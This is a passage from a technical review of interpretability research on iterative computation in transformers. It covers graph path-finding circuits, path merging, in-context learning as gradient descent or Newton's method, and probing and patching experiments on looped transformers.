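The evidence is strongest for the first two layers. After layer 1, the probe for whole arrows became perfect, and another probe, trained to read the goal at the positions where the model writes the path, reached an F1 score of 1.00, up from 0.03 before the layer. For layer 2, the researchers multiplied out the weight matrices and confirmed that the head attends to the arrow that ends at the goal. They could not do the same for later layers, because the MLPs in between change the inputs to those heads.

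The main evidence for the later layers is the causal scrubbing, which worked almost perfectly on paths of up to five steps. It shows that little in a head's output affects the answer except the node at the relevant height, but it doesn't show how the head found that node. Attention maps provide some evidence of how. Each head puts nearly all its weight on one arrow, and in the examples the researchers drew, these arrows form a chain leading up from the goal. A more direct test would be to swap in a different node and check that the next head fetches that node's parent.

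Programmers would call this an unrolled loop, because the loop's body appears several times in a row instead of once with an instruction to repeat it. The first layer prepares the data and the other five can each climb one level of the tree, so the loop stops after five steps even if the root is further away.

### What the model does when the path is too long

Some paths in a 16-node tree are much longer than five steps, and the model still solves most of them. For these it uses what Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens, which are positions that hold nothing the model still needs, such as commas or the starts of arrows that layer 1 has already copied elsewhere. In the first layer, each of these positions picks up some node of the tree as a subgoal. The same deduction heads then climb from all the subgoals at once, alongside the main climb from the goal.

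Suppose the path runs from 1 to 7 in numerical order, which takes six steps. After four layers, the last position holds 7, 6, 5 and 4. If a register token happened to start from 4, it now holds 4, 3, 2 and 1. The last two layers can copy this second stretch to the last position, where the two stretches join at 4. The model can then output 2 as the next node.

The register tokens in the arrow list come before the goal in the text, so their choice of subgoal cannot depend on it. The choice depended mostly on the token's position. The token at position 36, for example, usually started from node 6, unless node 6 had not yet appeared in the list or was a leaf. Whether a stored stretch is useful for a given goal is therefore partly luck, though several register tokens improve the odds.

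A probe could read the expected stretches from the register tokens after layer 4 with an F1 score of 0.93. The researchers had worked out these stretches from the attention maps, so the result confirms that the register tokens contain the information the heads appear to copy. To test whether the model uses it, they replaced the register tokens' activations after layer 4 with those from another tree, in 10 runs of 1,000 examples each. They chose trees in which the model had to decide between branches. The swap made no difference for paths of up to four steps and almost none at five, but it had a clear effect on longer ones, as one would expect if the main climb ends after five steps.

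The answers on long paths depended on both the register tokens and a heuristic that the last two layers apply. The heads in these layers read every arrow except those that start at the current node. Each of these arrows lowers the score of the node where it ends and raises the score of the node where it starts. Nodes already on the path also get lower scores.

In the small tree above, with the model at 7, the heads read 9→4, 5→9 and 5→3. Node 5 gains twice, node 9 gains once and loses once, nodes 4 and 3 only lose, and node 2 stays the same. The rule therefore favours 5, the only child of 7 with children of its own. This is the right answer here, and the rule reaches it without using the goal, but it would be little help if node 2 had children too. Such forks are less common on long paths, because the path uses up most of the 16 nodes.

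Probes for the current node's children fit this account, with F1 scores of 0 after layer 4, 0.48 after layer 5 and 0.98 after layer 6. The heuristic and the register tokens also explain why scrubbing the last two heads caused confident errors on long paths. When the researchers repeated the test without scrubbing what these two heads read from the register tokens and the ends of arrows, they recovered most of the performance on paths of every length.

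The detailed analysis covers only inputs that list the arrows from the leaves up to the root, although the model was trained on shuffled lists. For other orders, the researchers saw signs of similar mechanisms that use different register tokens. The task also made the circuit easier to find, since every arrow had separate tokens for its start and its end.

One step per layer also appears when a model has to chain facts stored in its weights, as in "the boss of the neighbour of Ann". *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports interventions on the people or things along such a chain. Changing the first one had its strongest effect in layer 1, changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing later ones mattered in later layers. The paper also proves that, in the worst case, the number of layers has to grow in proportion to the number of facts in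 the chain. The proof assumes a fixed width and precision, and attention patterns that do not depend on the question.

### Merging paths instead of following one

If all the facts are in the prompt, a model can combine them before identifying which ones it needs. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky tested this with a task in which the model goes back to the previous occurrence of the current token, moves to the token that followed it, and repeats both steps k times.

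*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) reports that the number of layers a trained model needed grew only with the logarithm of k, the number of hops in the task. The attention maps matched a construction in which each layer covers roughly twice as many hops as the one before.

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, found similar growth in models that search graphs. The arrows in these graphs never form a cycle, and a node can have several parents as well as several children. Given a start and a goal, the model has to name the next node on a path between them. The model can no longer find the path just by climbing from the goal, because a node with three parents has three ways up.

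The researchers measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps a model has to search to determine which way to go. Lookahead equals the length of the right path or of the longest wrong branch, whichever is shorter. In random graphs with 41 nodes, it is usually 1 or 2, and values above 6 almost never occur. The researchers therefore also built a balanced set of graphs, in which all lookaheads up to 20 were equally common and simple heuristics did not work.

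They trained six-layer models with one head per layer on 883 million examples. The model trained on random graphs did poorly on larger lookaheads, even those it had occasionally seen in training, such as 5. The model trained on the balanced set was nearly perfect on every kind of graph they tested.

The researchers suspected that this model worked by path merging. In this algorithm, each node's position stores the set of nodes reachable from that node. In every layer, each position finds a node at the edge of its set and adds that node's set to its own. On the chain 1→2→3→4→5, suppose node 1's set extends to 3 and node 3's set extends to 5. After one merge, node 1's set extends to 5. All positions merge at the same time, so the distance they cover can double with every layer. The algorithm would work equally well if each set instead held the nodes from which the given node can be reached.

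### Extracting the algorithm from the model

To check whether successive layers repeat the same step, Saparov and colleagues developed a method for tracing a model's computation on one input at a time. They started with the attention weights at the last token in the last layer. They set each weight to zero and then to the largest value in its row, and marked it as important if either change clearly lowered the score of the model's answer. Raising a weight matters because some heads attended to every token except one, and the exception carried the information.

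They then marked every weight in the earlier layers that affected either the answer or an important weight in the last layer. To find out why a head connected two positions, they changed one node's number throughout the input, or removed the information about one position, and checked whether the match between query and key changed. If it did, the head was using that information. Finally, they kept only the connections that formed an unbroken chain from the input to the answer.

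An input counted as explained if merges gave the last token every node on the correct path. The test covered 2,000 inputs, 100 for each lookahead. Path merging explained almost all of them in the trained models. The test did not detect path merging in an untrained model, so it does not find merges in just any model.

The method can trace connections without a reference algorithm, but it needs one to sort them. The researchers discarded any connection that was neither a merge nor a copy from a node linked to the start or the goal. They could therefore have missed a heuristic that worked alongside path merging, and they accept that the model may use such heuristics on some inputs. The method also takes a lot of computation, because a six-layer model with 128 tokens has 98,304 attention weights to examine per input, and each requires many further runs.

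In the traces, the models also often merged smaller sets than they could have. If the first layer only reads the arrows and the other five double the distance, six layers can cover 32 steps. These graphs required fewer, so training did not require every merge to be as large as possible. This would explain why a model trained on lookaheads up to 12 also handled 13 and 14 but nothing larger. It had learned to merge often enough for its training data rather than to double the distance in every layer.

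The researchers trained eight-layer models from 14 random starting points for each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Depth was probably not the obstacle, since eight layers could cover 128 steps if they merged perfectly. Larger models reached an early plateau sooner but were no more likely to get past it. Models that wrote out a search step by step needed only three or four layers, but they also had more difficulty with larger graphs. All these models were small and trained from scratch, so the results are weak evidence about what a large language model can learn.

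### Tripling the distance

In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain more exactly how far each layer can reach and why training sometimes produces a heuristic instead. The links in their graphs have no direction, and the model must predict whether a path connects each pair of nodes. The input is a table A in which the entry for two nodes is 1 if a link joins them or they are the same node, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying k copies of A together gives a table A^k, whose entry for two nodes is positive exactly when they are at most k steps apart.

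One attention layer can compute A^3. On a chain of nodes numbered from 1, the row for node 1 contains nodes 1 and 2, and the row for node 3 contains 2, 3 and 4. The two rows share node 2, so their dot product is positive and node 1 attends to node 3. It then copies that row, which includes node 4, three steps away. In the next layer, the row for node 1 extends to 4 and the row for node 7 extends from 4 to 10. They share node 4, so node 1 can now reach node 10, nine steps away. In symbols, the layers compute

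A · A · A = A^3

A^3 · A^3 · A^3 = A^9

and L layers can connect nodes up to 3^L steps apart. Ye and colleagues proved this for a simplified transformer that has no MLPs and stores each layer's output separately instead of adding it to the residual stream. They also proved that such a model cannot handle all graphs with distances of 3^L + 1, provided that none of its weights are negative.

The limit also held in trained models, even though the researchers did not force their weights to be positive. Simplified models were at least 99% accurate on connected pairs up to 9 steps apart with two layers, and up to 27 steps apart with three. Beyond these distances they were unreliable. A more standard two-layer transformer had the same limit of 9 steps.

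A model able to represent the method did not necessarily learn it. The researchers trained standard two-layer models on random graphs with 20 nodes, and these models got nearly every unseen graph of the same kind completely right. They got almost none right when the graphs were made of two separate 10-node chains, even though no two connected nodes are more than 9 steps apart. They also failed on graphs made of two separate clusters in which each node is linked to every other node in its cluster.

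The clusters suggest the reason, which is that a model can do well on random graphs by counting links, since two nodes with many links usually have a path between them. Ye and colleagues showed that the weights of their simplified model split into two parts, one that multiplies tables and one that compares the numbers of links. Training on graphs that are connected but too wide for the model strengthens the second part, because multiplication can't reach between the most distant nodes and counting links still gives the right answer. Training on graphs that fall into separate pieces weakens it, because it wrongly predicts paths between the pieces.

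If this explanation is right, removing the graphs that are too wide from the training data should help. The researchers retrained the standard two-layer model only on graphs with distances of up to 9, and it then solved the two chains and did better on the two clusters. In a simplified one-layer model, the same restriction raised the multiplying part's share of the weights to nearly 100%. When the training data included a few graphs beyond the limit, the model still solved the chains perfectly as long as that share stayed above roughly 90%. Models trained only on graphs well below the limit failed at longer distances.

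This evidence about the standard transformers comes from their answers. The distance limit and the effect of the training data are what one would expect from repeated multiplication, but Ye and colleagues traced the two parts only in the simplified models. Their account also doesn't obviously explain why Saparov and colleagues' models failed, since those models should have had enough layers for their training graphs.

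In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026), Ma and Sojoudi take the theory further for depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before backing up to try another. They construct a k-layer model that can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead before each move. Six layers can look 9 steps ahead, and each added layer roughly doubles the distance. They did not train these deeper models. Their training results are for a two-layer model with a fixed first layer, which learned to write out the search one move at a time. It is still unknown whether training would find the deeper construction.

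### A path-finder that does not step

A model can also find long paths without following or merging them in its layers. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to write the shortest path between two nodes in graphs of up to 10 nodes, and the models were 99.42% accurate. The first layer places every link of the graph on a kind of map, where links that are close in the graph are also close together. In the second layer, one head attends to the links at the current node and another to the links at the target.

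The researchers wrote an algorithm that builds such a map with a standard technique from graph theory. At each step, the algorithm follows the link at the current node that lies closest to a link at the target. It found a shortest path in 99.32% of the test cases. Distances on its map had a correlation of 0.92 with distances on the model's map.

This is weaker evidence than the interventions on the tree model, since two methods can be equally accurate for different reasons. However, the account also implies a minimum vector size. A graph with 10 nodes can have 45 links, so a full map should need vectors of at least 45 numbers. As predicted, models with 64 numbers per vector learned the task, while those with 32 failed unless the researchers limited the number of links.

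### Telling iteration from expansion

The following table compares how many steps of a path each method can cover. The numbers for path merging apply when the first layer only reads the arrows and every later merge is as large as possible.

| Layers | Climbing with deduction heads | Path merging | Repeated multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 27 |
| 6 | 5 | 32 | 729 |

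In a loose sense, all three methods are iterative. Repeated multiplication, for example, applies the same rule in every layer, raising the current table to the third power. But the table covers every pair of nodes, and a single update covers many steps of the path. It is therefore more useful to ask whether successive layers hold the states of a step-by-step solution. They do in the tree model, where each deduction head adds the next node up from the goal. In path merging and repeated multiplication, the layers hold results for increasingly long stretches of the graph, most of which are unrelated to the start or the goal. These two methods are parallel expansions, closely related to the associative scan.

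Experiments can also distinguish the two kinds of method. When the path doubles in length, a loop needs about twice as many layers, while an expansion that doubles its reach needs only one more. Patching can distinguish them on a single input. In layer 5 of the tree model, the last position reads the arrow between the third and fourth nodes above the goal. If the model is running a loop, changing the information stored at the arrow's position just before layer 5 should therefore change the climb. In an expansion, other positions would have picked up that information several layers earlier, so the same change should matter much less.

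A trained model may run a loop as only part of its computation. The tree model runs a loop at each of many positions in parallel, then joins the results. Its last two heads climb the tree on short paths but do something else on long ones. Someone who looked only at the model's accuracy might conclude that it could not be climbing one level at a time, because it has six layers and solves paths of more than five steps.

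## Does learning from examples in a prompt run an iterative solver?

A language model can often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, such as English words followed by their French translations, even though its weights don't change. Researchers call this in-context learning. According to one explanation, the model fits a small internal model to the examples during its forward pass, and each layer improves the fit by one step of an optimisation method. In-context learning would then be a loop across layers, like the climb in Brinkmann and colleagues' tree model, except that the state would be an improving estimate instead of a node.

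Most tests use linear regression. The prompt contains N examples, each with an input x_i (a list of numbers) and an output y_i = w·x_i, followed by a query input whose output the model must predict. The weights w are hidden and change from prompt to prompt, so the model cannot memorise them. Garg and colleagues showed in 2022 that transformers trained on such prompts predict about as well as least squares, the standard exact method, but this result doesn't show how they do it.

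### One gradient descent step in one attention layer

Gradient descent starts from a guess for w and repeatedly moves it in the direction that reduces the squared error on the examples fastest. With step size η, one step is

w_new = w − (η/N) Σ_i (w·x_i − y_i) x_i

Suppose each input is a single number, the true weight is 2, the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the query is 3. Starting from w = 0, the errors are −2 and −4. Multiplying each error by its input gives −2 and −8, which average −5. With η = 0.2, w rises from 0 to 1, and the prediction for the query rises from 0 to 3, halfway to the correct answer of 6.

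von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single attention head can do this calculation if it has no softmax. Such linear attention uses the dot products of queries and keys directly as weights. In their construction, each example is one token that holds both x_i and y_i, and the query token holds its input and a 0. The head's queries and keys are the x parts of the tokens. Its values are the errors of the initial guess w_0, and its output matrix multiplies the sum by η/N. Every token j then changes as follows:

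y_j ← y_j + (η/N) Σ_i (w_0·x_i − y_i)(x_i·x_j)

For the query token in the example, the dot products are 3 and 6 and the values are −2 and −4, so the weighted sum is −30. Multiplying by 0.2/2 gives −3. The model flips the sign when it reads out this number, so its prediction is 3, the same as before.

The head also changes the y parts of the examples from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2, the amounts that a weight of 1 leaves unexplained. A second layer with the same weights as the first can therefore take the next step.

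| After layer | y part, x = 1 | y part, x = 2 | y part, query | Prediction | Weight w in gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −5.25 | 5.25 | 1.75 |

The tokens store the remaining errors and the prediction so far, but never w. Each layer updates this state by the same rule.

### How closely trained models matched the construction

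Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of new regression problems, each with 10 examples and 10 numbers per input. They compared it with the hand-built layer set to its best step size. On 10,000 test problems, the two layers' predictions agreed almost perfectly, as did the regression weights implied by those predictions.

Two methods can give the same predictions, so the researchers also compared the matrices inside the layers. Only certain products of these matrices affect the output, and scaling one product up and the other down by the same factor leaves the output unchanged. After the researchers corrected for this factor, the trained matrices matched the hand-built ones. A layer that averaged the two sets of weights performed as well as either.

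The two layers also failed in similar ways, with errors that grew at the same rate when the inputs were larger than in training. When the researchers applied either layer repeatedly, its predictions diverged. After they reduced the updates to 75% of their size, both layers kept lowering the error over 50 steps.

This is unusually direct evidence, but it concerns only one step. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) also proves that no single linear attention layer can do better than one step of gradient descent on such problems, so successful training could hardly have produced anything else. Deeper models are more relevant to whether transformers loop.

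A linear layer that von Oswald and colleagues trained to run twice in a row did better than two steps of plain gradient descent. It matched a variant they call GD++, which also changes the inputs at every step:

x_j ← (I − γXXᵀ) x_j

X is the table of all example inputs, I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and γ is a single adjustable number. Gradient descent is slow when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, and this correction evens out the variation. The trained weights again matched the construction after rescaling.

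The match was looser in a five-layer model whose layers did not share weights. Its predictions agreed almost perfectly with GD++ once the researchers had tuned η and γ separately for each step, but averaging its weights with the hand-built ones generally made the model worse. A single softmax layer could not reproduce a gradient step, and deeper softmax models followed the construction less closely than linear ones.

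A two-layer model matched one step of gradient descent rather than two when inputs and outputs were in separate tokens, as in an ordinary prompt. Its first layer apparently copied each output next to its input.

### Newton's method as a rival explanation

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argued that ordinary transformers improve too quickly from layer to layer to be running gradient descent. Their alternative was iterative Newton's method, which approximates the least-squares formula. For single-number inputs, that formula divides Σ x_i y_i by S = Σ x_i². In the example above, this is 10/5 = 2. Newton's method finds 1/S by repeated multiplication:

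M_new = 2M − M S M

For longer inputs, S is a matrix and M approaches the inverse of S. The following table compares the weights obtained by starting from M = 0.1 with those from gradient descent.

| Newton iteration | M | Weight, 10M | Gradient descent steps to the same weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.1875 | 1.875 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.1992 | 1.992 | 8 |

Each iteration doubles the number of gradient descent steps covered, much as each round of path merging doubles the distance covered in a graph. This method and gradient descent are both loops, but they differ in how much a single pass can achieve. The state carried between passes is M in this method and w or the remaining errors in gradient descent.

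Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model with softmax attention on prompts with up to 40 examples and 20 numbers per input. They then froze the model and trained a separate readout for each layer, which gave 12 successive predictions for every query. They matched each layer to the number of Newton iterations whose errors were most similar to the layer's, and did the same with gradient descent steps.

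Between layers 3 and 9, each additional layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. A layer that performs one gradient step cannot do that, so the rate of progress distinguishes the two explanations. Measuring similarity alone would not have been enough, because both methods eventually reach the least-squares answer and resemble the later layers about equally well.

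A second test used inputs that varied 100 times as much in some directions as in others. Gradient descent then needed about 2,000 steps, but the transformer still performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, the same number as on the easier data. A separate step size for each direction would normally speed up gradient descent, but no fixed set of step sizes could work here because the directions changed with every prompt.

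These results are better evidence about speed than about mechanism. Fu and colleagues proved that a transformer can run k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers. A 12-layer model built that way could run only four, so the trained model must have been doing something else. A related method called BFGS also matched the layers, so the researchers claim only that transformers approximate some second-order method, meaning one that uses the curvature of the error. They compared predictions and did not look for M inside the model or alter it.

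The two accounts are also closer than their names suggest, because GD++ corrects for curvature too. Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) proved in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* that every layer of a linear transformer can be interpreted as a variant of gradient descent. Fu and colleagues accept that such a variant can approximate the inverse implicitly and converge as fast as Newton's method. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether plain gradient descent is enough, which it isn't for deeper models.

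Trained models may not all use the same solver. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) found that trained models shifted from resembling gradient descent to resembling exact formulas as model depth and data noise varied. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a transformer that computes the least-squares answer without iterating. It says the experimental evidence that training produces gradient descent is still unclear, but its own trained models also departed from its construction in places.

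### What theory shows about looped models

If the same layer runs several times, training only has to find one good step. In *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) proved that the best solution for a simplified looped transformer is gradient descent. Their model applies one linear attention layer L times. Training adjusts only a matrix A, which sets the step size in each direction, and a vector u. When u is zero, L passes perform exactly L steps of gradient descent with the step sizes set by A.

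They showed that at the lowest possible average error, u is zero and A is close to the inverse of the inputs' covariance, the matrix that describes how the inputs vary. They also proved that an idealised form of training comes close to this solution if u is fixed at zero and the inputs vary equally in all directions. Earlier proofs of this kind covered only a single layer.

The theorem leaves the model few alternatives to gradient descent. Its layer cannot change the x parts of the tokens, so it could not have learned GD++, which von Oswald and colleagues' looped model did learn. The guarantee also requires very long prompts:

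8Ld²/√n ≤ 1/2^(2L)

Here d is the number of values per input and n is the number of examples. For two passes and 10 values per input, n must be at least 655 million. But in Gatmiry and colleagues' experiments, A came close to the predicted matrix even with fewer examples than values per input.

*Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025), which studies the same solver as a loop in generated output, points out another gap in Gatmiry and colleagues' proof. Their bound on the error grows with the number of passes, and for long prompts it is weaker than what a single gradient step achieves, so the proof does not show that more passes help.

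The experiments suggest that the models run an iterative solver. Models trained with two or five passes kept improving when the researchers ran them for more passes at test time, even on inputs with a different covariance. One would expect this if each pass performs a generally useful step, but not if the procedure worked only for a fixed number of passes.

*Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) shows that training a linear transformer with more iterations moves it towards a general gradient descent solver. The transformer's predictions on unfamiliar data improve even when its error on familiar data is already zero. *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (2026) extends the theory to the power method, a different iterative algorithm.

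### Do pretrained language models work this way?

*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022) made the larger claim that language models implicitly perform gradient descent on ordinary text tasks. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) objected that the regression studies do not support this claim. Those studies trained models only on prompts of examples from one family of tasks, whereas language models learn from ordinary text.

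They also argued that real weights differ greatly from the construction's. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, an open language model from 2023, the construction would make more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices zero. LLaMA's matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This argument is weaker than it seems, because only the products of the matrices have to match the construction's, and a model could store the inputs along other directions with fewer zeros.

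The order of the examples poses a more serious problem. Gradient descent averages over all examples, so their order makes no difference. When Shen and colleagues put eight news classification examples in ten different orders, LLaMA's predictions varied considerably, and more than those of models fine-tuned on the same examples, even with training methods that depend on order.

Shen and colleagues then compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on four text tasks. They gave LLaMA up to eight examples in the prompt, or fine-tuned either the whole model or one layer's value matrix on the same examples. The two approaches differed in accuracy and in which words they made likely. The 10 most likely words overlapped less between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders. With eight examples, fine-tuning reached only 42% accuracy on news classification,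 and it took 512 examples to reach 69%.

This is good evidence against the claim that a prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence against von Oswald and colleagues' proposal that the solver fits a small model held in the activations. Shen and colleagues could not test every part of LLaMA that might contain such a model, and they acknowledge that a universal equivalence may be too strong a hypothesis to test.

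The objection about order has a partial answer. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, if attention cannot look ahead, the construction becomes online gradient descent, which processes the examples one after another. Their order then matters, but the method may never reach the best solution.

von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, addressed the difference in training. They trained transformers to predict the next item in sequences of number lists. In the simplest case, a hidden matrix, different for each sequence, turned each item into the next. The models could predict well by estimating that matrix from the items so far, but nothing in their training explicitly asked them to.

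The researchers call a solver that a model learns this way a mesa-optimiser, to distinguish it from the ordinary optimiser that trains the model. In their usage, it optimises the fit to the current sequence, and the term implies no broader goals.

Probes showed that the first layer combined each item with the one before, which gives later layers the input-output pairs they need. The later layers of the softmax models behaved almost like linear attention, at least when the items were long enough. As sequences got longer, the errors of the three-layer and seven-layer models fell almost exactly as those of a hand-written solver did after three and seven steps, respectively. The researchers had tuned this solver for accuracy, not to imitate the models.

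Most of the solver's steps improve an approximate matrix inverse, and a single gradient step then gives the prediction. Probes recovered both the transformed inputs and the next item more accurately in deeper layers, which suggests that the models refined the inverse and the prediction together. This again resembles a second-order method more than plain gradient descent.

The models could also use regression examples in a prompt without further training, and their error fell as the number of examples grew. They did worse than they could have because the first layer also paired each output with the next, unrelated input. A solver can therefore arise without explicit training on in-context learning, but these sequences were far simpler and more regular than text.

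In language models, similarity to gradient descent has proved hard to interpret. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) found that even untrained models, which cannot learn from a prompt, scored about as high as trained ones on the usual similarity measures. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) studied prompts that contain earlier answers with scores. Across several language models, attention correlated strongly with the scores, as it would if the models were moving towards the better answers. But the correspondence with an optimisation step is exact only under simplifying conditions.

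The main alternative is that a model recognises from the examples which familiar task it faces, without fitting anything to them. Some attention heads may then pass on a compact representation of that task, called a function vector. *When Context Sticks* (2026) cites a comparison by Yin and Steinhardt in which in-context learning in larger language models depended primarily on these heads. Task recognition would explain why eight examples helped LLaMA more in a prompt than in fine-tuning, since the model could draw on what it already knew. But it would not explain how the regression models handle weights they have never seen, so language models and regression models may well learn from examples in different ways.

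## When one block is reused, does each pass perform one step?

The looped regression models of Gatmiry and colleagues could implement few algorithms besides gradient descent, because each pass consisted of one simplified attention layer. A looped transformer with ordinary layers can implement many more, even though every pass uses the same weights. The block might reach the answer early and leave it unchanged on later passes, or it might improve a rough guess without any pass matching a step of the problem. It might also act like a deeper network and perform a different operation on each pass.

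To test the last possibility, researchers can train a deeper, untied network and compare it with the looped one. If the looped network runs a four-layer block eight times, the untied network has 32 layers, each with its own weights. It could reproduce the looped network almost exactly if its weights repeated every four layers. It can therefore represent nearly everything the looped network can, so any advantage of looping has to come from training.

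### Eight passes against 32 layers

Sesodia and colleagues compared the two designs on their task of following arrows around a cycle of 16 nodes, with walks of any length H from 1 to 15 hops. Training began with single hops and gradually added longer walks. The loss applied only to the last layer's output, so the models got no feedback on the intermediate nodes. A training run counted as a success if the model reached 80% accuracy at every H.

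| Training setting | Looped, 4 layers × 8 passes | Untied, 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.001 | 5 of 5 runs | 0 of 5 |
| Learning rate 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Learning rate 0.001, extra loss at layers 8, 16 and 24 | – | 2 of 5 |

The looped model is easier to train, over a wider range of learning rates, but an untied network can learn the same task. The first row overstates the difference because its learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, happened to suit the looped model. At 0.0003 the untied model did nearly as well, though it needed an average of about 55,000 steps, compared with the looped model's 45,000. The untied model also succeeded twice at the higher rate when its intermediate layers had to predict the next token too.

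At the higher rate, an effective depth of 32 was not enough to ensure success. Blocks of two, four and eight layers, each repeated to reach that depth, succeeded in at least four of five runs, but a 16-layer block run twice always failed. No model with an effective depth of 8 or less succeeded.

On a cycle of 16 nodes, 15 hops forward lead to the same place as one hop back, so no question needs more than eight steps. Sesodia and colleagues therefore also tried cycles of 32 nodes, at the rate that suited both designs. The untied model never got past one hop in three runs. The looped model mastered walks of up to six hops in one run, only one hop in another, and none in the third. These results are weak evidence that the looped model has an advantage on long walks.

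### The staircase

Sesodia and colleagues then trained linear probes to read each node of the walk from the residual stream at the position just before the answer. They counted a node as decodable once the probe's selectivity reached 0.5. The table gives the first layer at which each node of a four-hop walk was decodable, in one successful run of each kind.

| Model | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Answer |
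|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, learning rate 0.001 | 8 | 11 | 15 | 16 |
| Untied, learning rate 0.0003 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Untied with extra loss, learning rate 0.001 | 10 | 17 | 22 | 24 |

In the looped model, the nodes appeared one after another at fairly even intervals, a pattern the researchers call a staircase. In the untied model, no nodes appeared for 25 layers, and then all four appeared within five layers. The probes read only one position, so the untied model might have prepared the walk earlier at other positions. The extra loss produced a staircase in the untied model too, but with less regular steps.

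The number of hops per pass depended on how many passes the model had. On an eight-hop walk, a two-layer block with 16 passes advanced about one hop per pass in two of three runs. It reached the answer by pass 12, and no new node became decodable after that. The four-layer block with eight passes took about two passes to make the first hop and later made two hops in a single pass. An eight-layer block with four passes made several hops per pass.

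The models also seem to have walked forward even when going backward would have been shorter. For a walk of 12 hops, which ends at the same node as four hops back, probes on a 16-pass model read all 12 nodes of the forward route with a peak selectivity of at least 0.92. For the three nodes on the backward route, the peak was 0.29.

Some successful runs had no visible staircase. One 16-pass model answered 99% of eight-hop questions correctly even though hops 2 to 7 never became decodable. The logit lens was even less reliable, tracking the walk in only one run for each number of passes. In that run of the eight-pass model, it showed the node of hop t after pass t, with a probability that rose from 0.53 at hop 4 to 1.00 at hop 7. In the other runs, the model's output layer gave the intermediate nodes almost no probability and showed only the final answer.

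### Replacing the state in the middle of a walk

To test whether the model uses these states, Sesodia and colleagues gave it two prompts with the same cycle but different start nodes. After a given pass, they copied the state at the end of one prompt, the donor, into the model's computation on the other and let the remaining passes finish. In two of three runs, the model always gave the donor's answer on six-hop walks when the state was copied after pass 2 or later. In the third run, it did so only when the state was copied after pass 6 or later, when the walk may already have been over.

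The answer thus depends on the copied state, but that state may contain more than the current node. The last position can read the whole prompt, so after two passes it may hold information about the rest of the donor's walk. A stricter test used a donor with a different cycle. If the state held only the current node, the model should follow the donor's arrows up to the swap and the receiver's arrows after it. The model gave the node this predicts in up to 19% of cases in one of five runs, and in at most 6% in the other four, which is chance level for 16 nodes. So in most runs, the model could use the state only with the graph it came from.

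Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got a much cleaner result on another task in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*. Their prompts contain the rules of a small finite-state machine followed by 32 inputs, and the model has to give the state after each input. The block runs 32 times, and in these models the state at position k first becomes correct at pass k. The researchers took two prompts with the same rules whose inputs differed only up to position 8, and copied the vector at position 8 after pass 8 from one run to the other. All 24 remaining states and outputs, each read at the pass that computes it, then matched the run the vector came from. This worked in each of ten models, for all 237 pairs in which the swap should have made a difference.

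Attention in these models covers only the current and earlier positions, so the vector at position 8 could not contain the later answers. The model had to compute them from the state it received. This is close to the most direct evidence possible for a loop. However, both prompts had the same rules, so the test does not show that the state would work under different rules.

### Why skipping a pass tells so little

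Researchers have also tried simpler tests, such as skipping a pass to see if the answer changes, or measuring how similar successive passes are. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang and colleagues explain why these tests often fail. Many looped models settle after a while, so that another pass returns the same vectors it received. Such vectors are a fixed point of the block. With G for one pass and h* for the settled vectors,

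G(h*) = h*

Suppose a model has 12 passes and its vectors stop changing after pass 5. Skipping pass 9 then makes no difference, and passes 8 and 9 look identical because they act on the same vectors. Both results would hold whether the model found the answer by a shortcut in pass 1 or worked through five separate steps. Researchers could only distinguish these cases by testing the first five passes.

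Zhang and colleagues tested 64 looped models that were perfect on inputs of the training lengths. On longer inputs, the models ranged from complete failure to complete success. Skipping one pass preserved every correct answer in all 50 models that had enough correct answers to test. No measure of similarity between passes had a correlation stronger than ±0.32 with success on longer inputs.

### Convergence time

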